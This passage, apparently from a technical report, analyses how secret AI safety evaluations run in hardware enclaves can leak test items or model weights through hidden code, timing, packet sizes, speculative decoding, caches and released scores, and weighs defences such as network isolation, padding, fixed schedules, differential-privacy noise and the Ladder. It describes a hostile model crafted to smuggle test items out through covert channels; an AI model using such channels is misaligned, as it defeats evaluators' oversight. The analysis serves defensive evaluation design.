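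All these measures fail if the owner can break into the chip. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states, partly because the chips had not been tested enough in real use. Google's pilot two years later ran on an Nvidia H100, one of the chips they discussed.

### Hidden code and the allow-list

The model server's code is secret in many evaluations because it reveals how the company runs its models. The evaluator can't determine from attestation alone whether such code is safe. *In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that wants to run its secret algorithm on a hospital's patient records. The hospital would normally compare the program's fingerprint with the one it expects, but it can't work out the expected fingerprint without seeing the program. Even a program written in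 good faith may contain bugs that write data outside the enclave.

The 2026 procedure addresses this by limiting blacked-out code to an allow-list, an agreed set of functions that can't send data out. Trask and colleagues reason that any program can be broken down into functions too simple to contain a trade secret. A company's secret way of running a model may involve many calls to PyTorch, a public machine-learning library, but each call is a standard operation, such as adding two tables of numbers. A tool called syft-restrict checks the blacked-out code against the list, and the evaluator sees the result before approving the code.

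The allow-list covers code but not weights. It permits approved functions to multiply the weights regardless of how they make the model behave, so a model crafted to leak test items would pass the check without any forbidden call. Approved functions could also retain earlier questions, so the enclave still has to clear its memory between questions.

In AVERI's pilot, the check didn't cover all of Google's code either. The proprietary functions that the evaluators couldn't inspect also fell outside the allow-list, though nothing suggests that they sent anything out.

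Isaac and colleagues don't mention this exception when they say that Google cannot see the prompts. Their claim holds only if the surrounding system kept the uninspected code from sending the prompts out. Trask and colleagues report that the Gemini server communicated through a local link within the machine, which needs no network. They don't say whether anything would have stopped the server from also opening a network connection.

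Rival states would do better to run the whole model server in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with no network, and to inspect only the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from each other, instead of relying on inspection of the server's code. Checking a hypervisor is a much smaller job than checking a general-purpose operating system. According to Baker and colleagues, Linux has millions of lines of code, in which researchers have found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in recent years, while some public hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. A security expert they interviewed was confident that a hypervisor such as KVM would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. The owner could then keep its server code entirely secret, because a program that can't reach the outside doesn't need an allow-list.

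### Could the evaluator's code carry out the weights?

The evaluator's code can also be hidden, and it runs next to the owner's weights, so an evaluator could write it to hide pieces of the model in its results. For this reason, Trask and colleagues require that the functions in an evaluator's hidden code neither leak the model's secrets nor use the network. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclaves, says that an auditor who uses its "clean room" leaves with only the results of a computation that both sides agreed to, but those results could be large and contain hidden pieces of the model.

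Withholding the release can protect the test from its owner's rival, but it doesn't help the model owner, because the evaluator needs a result. The model owner's main protection is the model's size. Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of weights. At 16 bits each, one trillion weights take up 16 trillion bits, 100 million times as much as the 100-item test. Sending them out in full transcripts would take 10 million runs, or 2.5 million if the evaluator's code first compressed each weight to 4 bits. The 2,000 long agent runs in the earlier example, which produce a billion tokens of output, could carry only about 0.1% of the uncompressed weights.

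Limiting the speed of the outside connection would add to this protection. Scher and Thiergart propose such a limit to stop groups of chips from secretly joining a large training run elsewhere. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow outside link, which can carry text but not the data that training requires. If an enclave could send only a million bits per second, sending a full set of transcripts would take less than two seconds, while sending a trillion weights would take about six months.

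Neither limit protects small secrets. Hidden instructions for the model that are 500 tokens long take up 8,000 bits and would fit into half of one answer. The owner can keep its training methods and notes out of the enclave because the test doesn't need them, but it can't leave out facts that the software needs to run the model, such as the number of layers.

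## What do timing, answer length and memory use give away?

An enclave hides the contents of a run but not its duration. Even if the enclave has no network connection while the model answers, outsiders can see when the run starts and stops, and someone has to pay for the machine time in between. Such signals arise even if both sides are honest, but a model built to leak test items could also use them on purpose.

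### Who can watch a run

The side that launches the enclave can see how long the machines run, how much data goes in and out, and what the run costs. The cloud company can see the same things and can also time each message. An internet provider between the enclave and its users can see the size and timing of encrypted packets. The evaluator's code can observe the model most closely, because it runs next to the model and can time every reply. However, it can report what it finds only through the release.

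Google was both model owner and cloud host in the 2026 pilots, so it could have watched the tests of its own model. With a neutral host, the owner would learn the timings only if the host passed them on.

If a run can last up to an hour and an observer times it to the second, there are 3,600 possible durations, which can carry $\log_2 3{,}600 \approx 11.8$ bits, compared with 6.7 bits for a whole-number score. Timing the run to the millisecond adds only another 10 bits. The length of each answer can reveal much more. If each of 100 answers can have 1,000 different lengths, one run can carry $100 \times \log_2 1{,}000 \approx 1{,}000$ bits, so two runs would use up the earlier 2,000-bit output budget, even without counting any marks the enclave releases.

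An honest model's timings reveal much less than this, but the leak can still matter. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) credit Zhang and colleagues with showing that a model's total response time can reveal the language it is translating into, because some languages take more tokens. Refusals would affect response time in an evaluation too. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second, and a full answer takes 1,000 tokens but a refusal only 50. Each refusal shortens the run by 19 seconds. A run of 100 questions would last 33 minutes and 20 seconds with no refusals, and 23 minutes and 50 seconds with 30. An owner who was supposed to receive only a verdict could estimate how many questions were dangerous enough for its model to refuse.

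The bill contains much the same information as the running time. At $10 an hour, a bill rounded to the cent has 1,000 possible values within an hour, or about 10 bits. Lampson worried about this channel, and charging by the whole hour would close it.

### Packet sizes and streamed answers

Chat services usually stream their answers, sending text as soon as the model writes it. The encryption on web traffic hides the text but adds only a constant amount to its length, so if each packet holds one token, the packet's size shows how many characters the token has.

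Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, turned token lengths back into text. Lengths alone don't identify the text, since a sentence missing one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. They trained language models to guess each sentence from its token lengths and the sentence before it, and used sample chats to teach the models the target's writing style. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic were among those affected at the time.

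McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to learn only the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the size and timing of the packets, trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions, and tested them on phrasings not used in training. The classifiers scored above 98% for 17 of the models, on a measure where random guessing scores about 50% and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

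The researchers also projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper could still find 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms for 17 models. They extrapolated these figures from a much smaller test on a single topic. The topic was harder to detect with Google's models, perhaps partly because they send many tokens per packet. Gemini 1.5 Flash-Lite, an older relative of the model in the 2026 pilots, scored 81.9%. With that model, nearly every alarm would be false if one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic.

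Detecting a topic that many test items share takes a less accurate classifier than finding one target among 10,000 conversations. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 items concern power grids. A mediocre classifier that recognises 80% of those items and mistakes 20% of the others for them would flag about 32 of the 40 and 12 of the other 60, or 44 in total. The owner can measure both error rates on its own questions and correct for them, which gives an estimate of 40 items with a standard error of about 7. It could do this in one run, without receiving a score.

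There is little reason to stream answers during an evaluation, since they can wait until the run is over. The risk of leaks through timing and length returns if the model and the grader run on separate machines, or if staff read the answers as they arrive. In the 2026 pilot, the encrypted prompts and answers had to cross Google's cloud, so Google could in principle have measured their sizes, though nothing suggests that it did.

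The size of the test can leak before the run starts. At about 4.5 characters per token, 100 items of 100 tokens make a file of about 45,000 characters, and encryption barely changes its size. To hide the size, the evaluator can pad the file to a million characters before uploading it, which takes almost no extra resources.

### Guess-ahead decoding

Many services speed up a large model with speculative decoding. A smaller model, or a lookup in stored text, guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one step. The step produces several tokens if the guesses are right and only one if they are wrong. Predictable passages come out in bigger bursts, so the pattern of bursts depends on the text.

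In *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024), Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues tested whether this pattern reveals which question was asked. They put 50 medical questions to models that used four versions of the technique, recorded the bursts, and trained a classifier to match new recordings to questions. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. At a temperature of 0.3, the classifier was right 77.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the version. At 1.0, where answers vary more, it was right 24% to 99.6% of the time. When they trained it on questions about common diseases instead of the real questions, it still identified the disease or symptoms 20% to 40% of the time. Hiding the length of individual tokens, which would defeat Weiss and colleagues' attack, left the accuracy above 50%.

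The owner of a tested model is better placed than an eavesdropper to identify questions from these patterns. It has the model and knows how the guessing works, so it could run thousands of public chemistry questions in advance, record the pattern for each, and might then recognise any that the evaluator reused. Evaluators often set the temperature low to make results repeatable, which makes the patterns repeatable too. Picking one question out of thousands is harder than picking one out of 50, and Wei and colleagues didn't measure how much harder. If the owner has never seen a question, it could learn at most the topic.

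The same technique can expose the owner's design to the evaluator. One version takes its guesses from a store of text. Wei and colleagues extracted the contents of such a store at more than 25 tokens per second by sending crafted prompts and noting which guesses were right. At that rate, an evaluator's code could collect 90,000 tokens in an hour, which would fit in one set of full transcripts but not in a score.

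### Shared caches and memory access

A service can also save time by keeping its calculations for text it has recently processed. If a new prompt begins with the same words, the service reuses those calculations and replies sooner. According to McDonald and Bar Or, Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker using the same server could work out what other users had asked by sending prompts and timing the replies.

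This could expose a test item if the owner or another evaluator could query the server after the test had passed through it. Clearing the enclave between questions and between runs, which is already necessary to contain a hostile model, leaves them nothing to probe. It also stops questions with the same opening from finishing noticeably sooner than the rest.

Encrypting memory hides what the stored records contain but not which ones a program reads. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, measured this leak for models that answer questions from a private collection of documents. An ordinary system reads only the documents that best match the question, and an observer who guessed among those picked a relevant one 63% of the time. When the system instead read every document in the same order for every question, the observer's success rate fell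 to 5%.

In an evaluation, this is mainly a concern for agent tasks, where the evaluator loads copies of web pages for the model to consult. The host wouldn't know which page was stored where, but it might match the sizes of the pages the model opened to pages on the public web and so learn what a task was about. Reading every page for every lookup would prevent this but take far too long. Duddu and He's models needed 1.9 to 3.2 seconds per document, so each lookup over 1,000 pages would take at least half an hour. They say their method becomes prohibitive above 100,000 records.

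### Chips that skip zeros

Some chips save time by skipping multiplications by zero. The number of zeros inside a model depends on its input, so the input affects how fast the model runs on these chips.

*FEATUREBLEED* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can infer private data from how long a service takes to reply. The attacker is a customer who asks the service about a person. The service looks up a private fact, such as which operation the person had, feeds it into its model and returns only a label. The attacker times the reply and needs no access to the machine. With ten possible operations, the researchers identified the right one 61% of the time on two kinds of Intel hardware and 70% of the time on an Nvidia A100, compared with 10% for random guessing. On medical images with 11 possible labels, they averaged only 25%.

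Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings, said they couldn't guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended software defences. Turning off zero-skipping would have doubled the running time.

A secret question could in principle affect a language model's speed in the same way, so an owner who could time single answers might learn something about the question's topic. But the gaps that Asher and colleagues measured were mostly 20,000 to 30,000 processor cycles, or about 10 microseconds at 3 gigahertz, far too small to show in the total duration of a run. Their largest model had only about a million weights. The signal generally grew with model size, which is a reason for concern, but many language models use smooth functions that rarely produce exact zeros. Without tests on large language models, this effect is a weaker reason for concern than streaming or speculative decoding.

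### What timing shows about the model's design

An evaluator's code with access to a clock can estimate the model's size. To write one token, the chips have to read every weight that the token uses. If they can read 3 trillion bytes per second and the model takes 50 milliseconds per token, they can read at most 150 billion bytes per token, which is 75 billion weights at 16 bits each, or 300 billion at 4 bits. The estimate would be less precise if the model handled several questions at once. A rough size estimate takes only a few bits, so the code could hide it in a score.

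Models too big for one chip may leak more information through the timing of messages between chips, a risk Trask and colleagues flagged after the 2024 pilot. The pilot couldn't test this because GPT-2 fits on a single chip.

If an owner splits a model across several chips, each chip passes the hidden state for every token to the next. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each is 8,192 bytes, so anyone who can measure the traffic per token could work out the hidden size. They could also count the messages per token to find how many parts the model is split into. An evaluator that rented the machines could learn both, even if the links were encrypted.

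The same traffic could also reveal the length of every test question to an owner that hosted the cluster. When a model first reads a question, it can process all the tokens together, so a 100-token question would produce a message of about 819,000 bytes, and a 200-token question would produce one twice as long.

### What the defences cost

Researchers have measured several defences, though mostly on chat services and small models.

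| Defence | Measured by | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | McDonald and Bar Or | Score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | Not reported |
| Sending five tokens per packet | McDonald and Bar Or | Score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% | Not reported |
| Sending fake packets | McDonald and Bar Or | Score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Combining tokens from several steps | Wei and colleagues | Accuracy fell by up to 50% | No padding |
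| Random padding | Wei and colleagues | Accuracy fell by 70% | Up to 8.7 times the data per packet |
| Padding every packet to one size | Wei and colleagues | Accuracy fell by 98% | 230 times the data per packet |
| Holding replies until the worst-case time | Asher and colleagues | Hides timing differences | 7.24% slower on average |
| Reading every document | Duddu and He | Correct guesses fell from 63% to 5% | 41% to 132% more time for one user |

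McDonald and Bar Or's figures in the table are for GPT-4o mini, on which the defences worked unusually poorly. For most models they tested, sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk.

Several companies have adopted padding. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined and some never replied. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI adds random text of varying length to each streamed message, and Microsoft's Azure service does the same. Microsoft considers the attack on Azure no longer a practical risk, but it is judging its own fix, and its concern is eavesdroppers looking for rare conversations. With a classifier that still scores 92.9%, an owner could learn a good deal about the mix of topics in a 100-item test.

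An evaluation can use defences that would be impractical for a chat service. If the 100 answers contain 100,000 tokens, their text takes up about 450,000 bytes, and 230 times that is about 100 megabytes. Sending this over the earlier connection, limited to a million bits per second, would take only about 14 minutes. A simpler defence is to send all the answers after the run in a single file, padded to a fixed size.

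Hiding how long the model takes to write its answers adds more overhead. Duddu and He make their model write a fixed number of tokens for each batch of questions, $32 + 16k$ for $k$ questions, so a batch of eight always takes 160 tokens. The model writes its answers and then fills the remaining space with padding, which the system removes before scoring. The paper doesn't report the padding's overhead separately. It would probably be modest for answers this short, but if a test allowed 10,000 tokens per answer and the average answer took 1,000, the model would have to write ten times as much.

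Processing questions in batches reduces the waste. Duddu and He found that a batch of eight took about as long as a single question, roughly two seconds. A batch runs until its longest answer ends, so the shorter answers already wait for the longest one. Batching also hides the length of each answer. If the enclave processed the 100 questions in batches of ten, an observer would see 10 durations instead of 100 lengths, which would cut the limit on leakage from about 1,000 bits to about 100.

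The padding also has to cover everything that runs alongside the model. Duddu and He use a second model to check each answer for private information and a rewriting step to remove it. They found that an answer that passed the check took 10.5 to 11.8 seconds in total, while one that needed rewriting took 40 to 41 seconds. Unless the system hid that difference, anyone timing it could tell which answers had failed the check. A copying detector or a routine that rewrites answers would create the same problem in an evaluation.

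A fixed schedule hides all of these from an observer who sees only when the enclave starts, stops and sends something. The two sides reserve the machines for an hour, and the enclave releases its result and shuts down exactly when the hour ends. The table compares this with rounding the duration up, assuming that a run usually takes about 40 minutes and at most an hour.

| When the enclave releases its result | Possible durations | Bits per run | Bits over 20 runs | Average idle time per run |
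|---|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as it finishes | 3,600 | 11.8 | 236 | None |
| At the next full minute | 60 | 5.9 | 118 | 30 seconds |
| At the next ten-minute mark | 6 | 2.6 | 52 | 5 minutes |
| Always after one hour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes |

Over 20 runs, the fixed hour would leave the machines idle for a total of 6 hours and 40 minutes, raising the cost of the computation by half. That is a small expense for two states trying to keep a weapons test secret. But a fixed schedule doesn't hide the traffic between chips or the document reads during the hour. It also doesn't stop an evaluator's code from timing the model from inside. To prevent this, the routine that passes questions to the model could return all the answers together at a set time, and the enclave could deny the code any other way to time the model.

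The one-hour limit has to be long enough for the slowest honest run. If the enclave counted unfinished questions as wrong, an owner who wanted a low score could supply software that answered slowly. The two sides could instead agree on a minimum speed and void any run that fell below it. Voiding a run would add a third possible value to the verdict, as an error message does.

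## How much do noise, rounding and run limits protect a small test set?

A fixed schedule hides how long a run took, but the enclave still releases a result. A model owner who submits versions built to probe the test can learn its mix of topics from a few exact scores. To limit this, the evaluator can add random noise to each score, round it, announce only clear improvements, or allow fewer runs. These measures reduce the usefulness of the results more on a test of 100 items than on one of 10,000, because each item is a larger share of the score.

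### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any single entry in the underlying data. NIST (2025) describes it as a way to quantify the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. In an evaluation, the dataset is the secret test, and each test item takes the place of an individual.

Suppose $T$ and $T'$ are two tests that differ in only one item, and $M$ is a procedure that runs a test and publishes a partly random score. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

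$$\Pr[M(T) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(T') \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Swapping one item can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.11 at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, and by at most about 2.7 at an $\varepsilon$ of 1. Suppose a rival thinks an item is equally likely to concern a particular nerve agent or something harmless. If it does concern the nerve agent, a published score can raise the rival's confidence of that from 50% to at most about 52.5% at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, 73% at 1 and 99.3% at 5.

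The usual method is to add Laplace noise, a random number that is most likely to be near zero and has probability density proportional to $e^{-|x|/b}$. One item can change the score on an $n$-item test by at most $1/n$, so the noise needs a scale of

$$b = \frac{1}{n\varepsilon}$$

and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,b$.

This calculation holds only if a fresh copy of the model answers each question. A hostile model that could remember the whole test might answer everything correctly if it had seen one particular question and everything incorrectly otherwise. That question would then move the score from 0 to 100, and noise designed to hide a one-point change wouldn't hide it.

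### Noise on tests of different sizes

For the 100-item test at an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the noise has a scale of 1 point and a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. For a model that gets half its answers right, the sampling error is 5 points and the noise raises the total error only to 5.2, so a single noisy score is almost as useful as an exact one.

Repeated runs need much more noise for the same protection. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, explains that several differentially private analyses of the same data are still differentially private together, but with a weaker guarantee. Under the simplest rule, the epsilons add up. To keep the total $\varepsilon$ at 1 over 20 releases, the enclave has to give each release an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. The noise on each score then has a standard deviation of 28 points, and a model with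 a true score of 30 would appear to score 60 or more about 11% of the time. If the enclave kept the noise at 1.4 points instead, the total $\varepsilon$ would be 20, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of up to 485 million.

The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger tests, with a total $\varepsilon$ of 1. All errors are standard deviations in percentage points.

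| Items in the test | Sampling error at a 50% score | Noise on a single release | Noise on each of 20 releases, simple rule | Noise on each of 20 releases, tighter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 7.1 | 141 | 83 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 28 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Twenty noisy scores are quite usable when the test set has 1,000 items, but when it has only 20, the noise on each score is larger than the whole scale from 0 to 100.

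The tighter rule in the last column accepts a small probability, $\delta$, that the guarantee fails. One well-known version is the advanced composition theorem, which *On Differentially Private Sampling from Gaussian and Product Distributions* (2023) states as follows. If each of $k$ releases has an $\varepsilon$ of $\varepsilon_0$ and no chance of failure, the total is

$$\varepsilon_1 = \left(\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1)\right)\varepsilon_0.$$

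For 1,000 releases of the 100-item test, with $\delta$ at 1 in 100,000, this cuts the noise from about 1,400 points to about 220, which still makes the score worthless. For 20 releases it gives 32 points of noise, more than simple addition gives.

The figures in the table use Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, and an exact calculation of its combined effect, with the same $\delta$. Averaging 20 such scores shrinks their noise by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. Twenty scores with 16.7 points of noise each therefore reveal about as much as one score with 3.7 points, which is what a single Gaussian release needs for this guarantee. This method needs less noise, but 17 points per score is still more than three times the sampling error.

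The enclave could send the evaluator exact scores and add noise only to the owner's copy, since the evaluator already has the test. This would suit companies that trust each other to keep the exact figures private. A state whose model had failed would probably demand the exact score, and the evaluator would then have to choose between defending its finding and protecting its test.

### Why the topic mix still shows

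Differential privacy hides single items much better than groups of them. If 20 related items change together, the score on a 100-item test can move by 20 points. The group's $\varepsilon$ is also 20 times larger, so an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for each item becomes 20 for the group, which is a much weaker guarantee.

In the earlier example, a state counted the 40 power-grid items in a test by submitting a model that answered only those questions. With 1.4 points of noise, a single run would still give the state an estimate of 40, give or take about 1.4. Even 28 points of noise wouldn't fully hide the count, because the state could repeat the probe in all 20 runs and average the results to get 40, give or take 6. That much noise would make every honest score nearly useless, and the state would still have a fair idea of how much the evaluator worries about power grids.

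Protecting a block of 20 items as well as the simple rule protects a single item would take 20 times as much noise, or 28 points on one release and about 570 points on each of 20 releases. The evaluator would do better to change how it calculates the score. If the enclave averages the five topic scores with equal weight, a model that answers only the power-grid questions scores 20 whether the test has 5 of them or 50. The state learns that the test covers the power grid, but not how many questions it has on that topic.

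With topics of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 items, equal weighting raises the sampling error only slightly, from 5.0 to 5.8 points. But an item in the smallest topic then moves the score by 2.5 points instead of 1, so hiding it takes 2.5 times as much noise. The state could also probe within a topic. For example, it could learn what share of the nerve-agent questions are about production by testing a version that answered only those.

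### Rounding and the Ladder

Rounding a 0–100 score to the nearest 10 points leaves 11 possible values, so each score carries at most 3.46 bits. At that rate, 20 runs leak at most 69 bits and 1,000 runs leak at most 3,460 bits.

Rounding doesn't protect individual items the way noise does. If the enclave rounds 64 down to 60 and 65 up to 70, an owner whose model scores close to that boundary can see the effect of a single item with certainty. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that an output can be short without being differentially private, and vice versa. The enclave can add noise and then round, which makes the output both short and differentially private, because rounding a noisy score can't weaken its privacy guarantee.

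Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* reduces leakage over many runs by announcing only clear improvements. The enclave would publish the first score. When a later version beats the last published score by more than a fixed step, such as 10 points, the enclave publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, it publishes the old score again, and the owner doesn't learn whether the new version did slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

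Their proof counts how many bits it takes to write down everything the owner sees:

1. Between improvements, the published figure stays the same. A list of the runs that set a record, with the new figure for each, is therefore enough to reconstruct the whole sequence.
2. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each record beats the last by at least the step $\eta$, so the list has at most about $1/\eta + 1$ entries.
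3. With $t$ runs, it takes at most $\log_2(2t)$ bits to say which run set a record and $\log_2(2/\eta)$ bits to give the new figure, or $\log_2(4t/\eta)$ together.
4. Allowing one more entry for the length of the sequence, the total is at most
$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log_2\frac{4t}{\eta} \text{ bits.}$$

Blum and Hardt's formula gives about 183 bits for a step of 0.1 and 1,000 runs. For 20 runs it gives 116 bits, which is worse than simple rounding. They wanted a formula for long contests and did not need a precise count for short ones. Counting the possible sequences directly gives a much lower figure for 20 runs. The published record can only stay the same or rise through 11 values, so there are 30,045,015 possible sequences, or just under 25 bits.

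| Release | Limit over 20 runs | Limit over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Score rounded to the nearest 10 points | 69 bits | 3,460 bits |
| Ladder with steps of 10 points, Blum and Hardt's formula | 116 bits | 183 bits |
| Ladder with steps of 10 points, direct count | 25 bits | 78 bits |

Ordinary competitors seem to lose little under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle photo-quality contest with 1,785 valid submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. Two places changed in the top ten of the private leaderboard and three in the top ten of the public one, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

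*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes a weakness in that self-adjusting version. The step depends on how much two submissions differ, so it shrinks when they are nearly identical. On a 100-item test, correcting two answers raises the score by 2 points and lowers the step to about 1.4 points, so the enclave would announce the improvement. An owner could use this to search for a pair of questions on a chosen subject. A fixed step avoids the problem.

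Even with a fixed step, the Ladder reveals roughly how the test is divided among topics. Suppose a state submits a model that answers only power-grid questions, then resubmits it after adding nerve agents, pathogens and nuclear weapons one at a time. Its true scores would be 40, 65, 80 and 92, and the Ladder would publish 40, 70, 70 and 90. From the first two published scores, the state could tell that the test has between 21 and 39 nerve-agent items (the true number is 25).

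The Ladder also suits contests better than safety tests. If one version of a model scores 70 on dangerous chemistry and the owner then removes most of that knowledge, the Ladder will still show 70. Reversing it to show the lowest score would let an owner submit a harmless-looking version first and then a more dangerous one unnoticed. The evaluator would need the exact score of each version and could use the Ladder only to decide what to tell the owner.

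### The reusable holdout

A holdout is a set of examples that researchers keep back to check a model they trained on other data. If they check too often, they start fitting the model to the holdout. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout to prevent this. For an evaluation, the evaluator could publish a practice test on the same subjects, and the algorithm would work roughly as follows:

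1. The enclave scores the model on both the practice test and the secret test.
2. It adds noise to the gap between the two scores and compares it with a threshold that also contains noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, the enclave releases the practice score, which the owner could have calculated alone. The owner learns only that the secret score is similar.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, the enclave releases the secret score with noise added, and reduces a budget $B$ by one.
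5. When the budget runs out, the enclave stops answering.

A state that submitted probing models would soon use up its budget, because a model that answers only power-grid questions will probably score differently on the two tests. Honest owners would use little of theirs, unless their models had memorised the practice questions.

The guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of $2B/(\sigma n)$, where $B$ is the budget, $n$ is the number of test items and $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise on a released score. With 100 items, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a budget of one, the noise on a released score has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the noise on the comparison is four times as large, about 11 points. Raising the budget to five at the same $\varepsilon$ increases these to 14 and 57 points, and the enclave can no longer tell whether the scores agree. With 1,000 items and a budget of five, they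 are 1.4 and 5.7 points, which is workable.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) combines the two ideas by adding noise to the Ladder, both when it compares scores and when it publishes one. The privacy loss then grows with the number of published improvements instead of the number of runs. The accuracy guarantee is still designed for large tests, because the theorem Hardt relies on would need about 90,000 items to guarantee a test score within 10 points of the model's true ability.

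### Limits on reusing a test

These methods aim to keep published scores accurate even as developers adapt to them. Zheng calculates that, ignoring a logarithmic factor, the Ladder needs about 1,000 items to support steps of 10 points and a million to support steps of 1 point. By the same rule, a 100-item test would support steps of about 22 points. The required size also grows with the number of accounts one competitor holds, so if a state submitted models through eight companies, the smallest safe step on that test would double to about 43 points.

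Hardt cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can keep its answers accurate for more than roughly $n^2$ questions on a test of $n$ items if the questioner chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. For 100 items, $n^2$ is 10,000, about the number of scores that Chollet and colleagues estimated the ARC organisers had reported on 100 private tasks. The proofs show how the limit grows with the size of the test but don't fix an exact number, so this doesn't show that the ARC scores had become inaccurate. An evaluation with 20 runs is far below the limit, but that doesn't guarantee secrecy, because 20 scores can accurately measure ability and still reveal the test's topic mix.

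Reporting scores by topic makes a test set harder to reuse. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies tests that report several scores, which users may weight differently. Only a new record releases information when there is one score, but with several, a model can be best under one weighting and not another, so many more submissions trigger a release. For a fixed number of topics, the test size needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does with a single score. But once the number of topics is proportional to that logarithm, the test size has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions, as if the evaluator had published every score.

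Allouah and Duchi also attacked four public language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router that sent every question to one of two existing models, chosen at random, and the attacker then combined the promising routers by majority vote. On HELM Capabilities, which has five tasks, the final router often ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. This happened in 93% of trials when the attacker saw task scores and in 56% when it saw only overall records. The attack took 32,768 submissions, and they leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. They propose a noisy Ladder that publishes a model's task scores only if it clearly improves on earlier models under some weighting of the tasks.

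Topic scores need more noise too, because each one is based on fewer items. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, a single score for the 8-item topic would need noise with a standard deviation of about 18 points.

### Fewer runs and fresh questions

A limit on scored runs is the simplest defence and doesn't distort any score. With only three whole-number scores, as in the earlier example, an owner can't be sure of finding the exact topic mix. If the enclave rounds scores to the nearest 10 points, the limit can be six runs, because each score carries about half as many bits. The owner could still learn the approximate mix. The agreement should cap the total number of runs, not just the rate, because Whitehill's attack on the Kaggle contest stayed within the daily limit.

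A company that makes 27 versions of a model, as Meta did before releasing Llama 4, would then have to choose which ones to submit. It could use the public practice test during development and the secret test only for versions it intended to release. The ARC Prize organisers similarly introduced separate sets of tasks for interim and final scores. Chollet and colleagues expected this to eliminate the risk of overfitting to the final set, which is reasonable if competitors see no scores from that set until the contest ends.

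Alternatively, the evaluator can write new questions for every run. Twenty runs of 100 items would take 2,000 items. Since each item would affect only one score, 1.4 points of noise per score would be enough for an $\varepsilon$ of 1. But the evaluator could instead use all 2,000 items in every run. Under the simple rule, the noise on each of the 20 scores would again be 1.4 points, and the sampling error would fall from 5 points to 1.1. Fresh items are therefore no better than a large test at preventing leakage through scores. However, each submitted model reads only 100 of them, so a hostile model or a broken enclave exposes fewer questions in any one run. Fresh items also require only 2,000 answers in total, compared with 40,000 for the large test.

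The enclave could also draw 100 items at random from a secret pool of 1,000 for each run, without revealing which. Each item would then have only a 10% chance of affecting a particular score, so each of 20 scores would need about 3.4 points of noise, compared with 28 for a fixed 100-item test. Over the 20 runs, however, the submitted models would together receive about 88% of the pool.

Fresh questions don't hide the topic mix if every new set follows the same plan. They also make model versions harder to compare. If the model gets half its answers right and items vary in difficulty as assumed earlier, the difference between two versions' scores has a standard error of about 5 percentage points when they answer the same items and 7 when they answer different ones.

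Writing the questions may be the biggest obstacle. If a specialist and a reviewer together spent ten hours on each item, at $100 an hour, 100 items would cost $100,000 and 2,000 would cost $2 million. A government could easily afford that, but the larger set would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's full-time work. Few people have both the knowledge of nerve agents and the clearance to write such questions, and their time is probably scarcer than the money.

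As a compromise, the evaluator could replace only some of the questions after each run. If it retired 10 of the 100 each time, 20 runs would take 290 questions, and no question would be used in more than ten runs. The noise needed on each score would halve, to 14 points. The evaluator could still use retired questions to test its own country's models, but it couldn't safely publish the dangerous ones.

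### Use in real evaluations

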